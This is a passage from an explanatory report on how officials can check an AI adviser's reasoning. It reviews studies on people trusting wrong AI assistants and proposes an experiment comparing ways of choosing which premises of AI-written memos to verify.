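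Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people learn to distrust a bad adviser only if someone tells them the right answers. Participants discussed five difficult questions with an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer in one group and for the wrong answer in another. With feedback after each conversation, people relied on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

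The questions were hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47% of these two-choice questions right, about what they would have got by guessing. People who know more about a subject may notice bad advice sooner, but a minister judging a foreign supplier's intentions may be in a similar position to those students.

Checking individual premises can provide prompt feedback, which strategic decisions rarely do. The government may never learn whether buying the reserve was right, but it can find out within days whether the cavern leaks. An office that records the result of every check would gradually learn how often its AI adviser is right about the kinds of claim it can check. A good record on prices and engineering wouldn't show that the adviser's forecasts are equally good.

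### Agreeing with the conclusion

People may also check an AI system's reasoning less carefully when they agree with its judgment. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) make this claim in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, citing *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers.

A minister who already wants the gas reserve is therefore a poor choice to review the case for it. One precaution is to give reviewers the list of premises before they see the recommendation. Another is to include someone who opposes the purchase, since that person has a reason to read the premises closely.

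People do not always want agreement, though. Park and colleagues asked 121 participants which of three AI advisers they would consult about everyday moral dilemmas. The most popular choice, at 40%, was an adviser that appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. The other two recommended the option those values favoured. The study measured stated preferences and did not test how well people check advisers, but it suggests that a well-argued objection might be more welcome than officials fear.

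### A direct trial

None of these experiments compares ways of choosing which premises to check. A trial that did could work like this:

1. Researchers write a set of memos, each recommending one of two options on the basis of 12 premises. In half the memos the recommendation is right. In the other half, a false load-bearing premise makes it wrong. Every memo also contains a false premise that doesn't matter.
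2. Each participant may check three premises per memo. One group chooses freely, a second checks the three with the highest value of information, and a computer picks three at random for the third.
3. Participants see the evidence on those three premises and choose an option.
4. The researchers compare the net benefit of the choices and the time each group took.

The memos with sound recommendations are needed because without them, a method that only made people suspicious of everything would appear to work. The random group separates the benefit of choosing checks well from the benefit of checking anything at all. The probabilities behind the second group's ranking must come from people who don't know which premises are false, or the ranking would reveal which ones are.

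The trial should also record what people do with the evidence. If a group finds the false premise that the recommendation depends on 80% of the time but changes its choice in only half of those cases, a better ranking of premises wouldn't help it much, because it already chooses its checks well but often fails to act on the results.

Some memos would be more informative than others. If all the checks in a memo were worth the same, no ranking could do better than choosing one at random. In the gas case, one perfect check chosen at random from the four is worth about 0.24 billion on average, while the best is worth 0.55 billion, so a good ranking could help.

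Suppose people decide correctly 60% of the time when they choose their own checks and 70% of the time when they use the ranking. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial needs about 350 decisions in each group. If each person judges eight memos, that takes at least 44 people per group, and probably more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Recruiting that many should be possible, since *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an online experiment with 214 people. They worked with AI-written plans and drafts under one of four randomly assigned conditions designed to make them think about the plans.

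A trial with invented memos would not test how well people find unstated premises, because participants would receive a finished list. It also would not test how people decide when they have to answer to voters for the result. A government office that receives many AI memos could run a second trial by randomly assigning real memos to either its usual review or a review guided by the ranking. It would have to count errors found and recommendations changed, because the results of the decisions would arrive too late. With 500 memos a year, the office would need about 17 months to collect 350 for each group.
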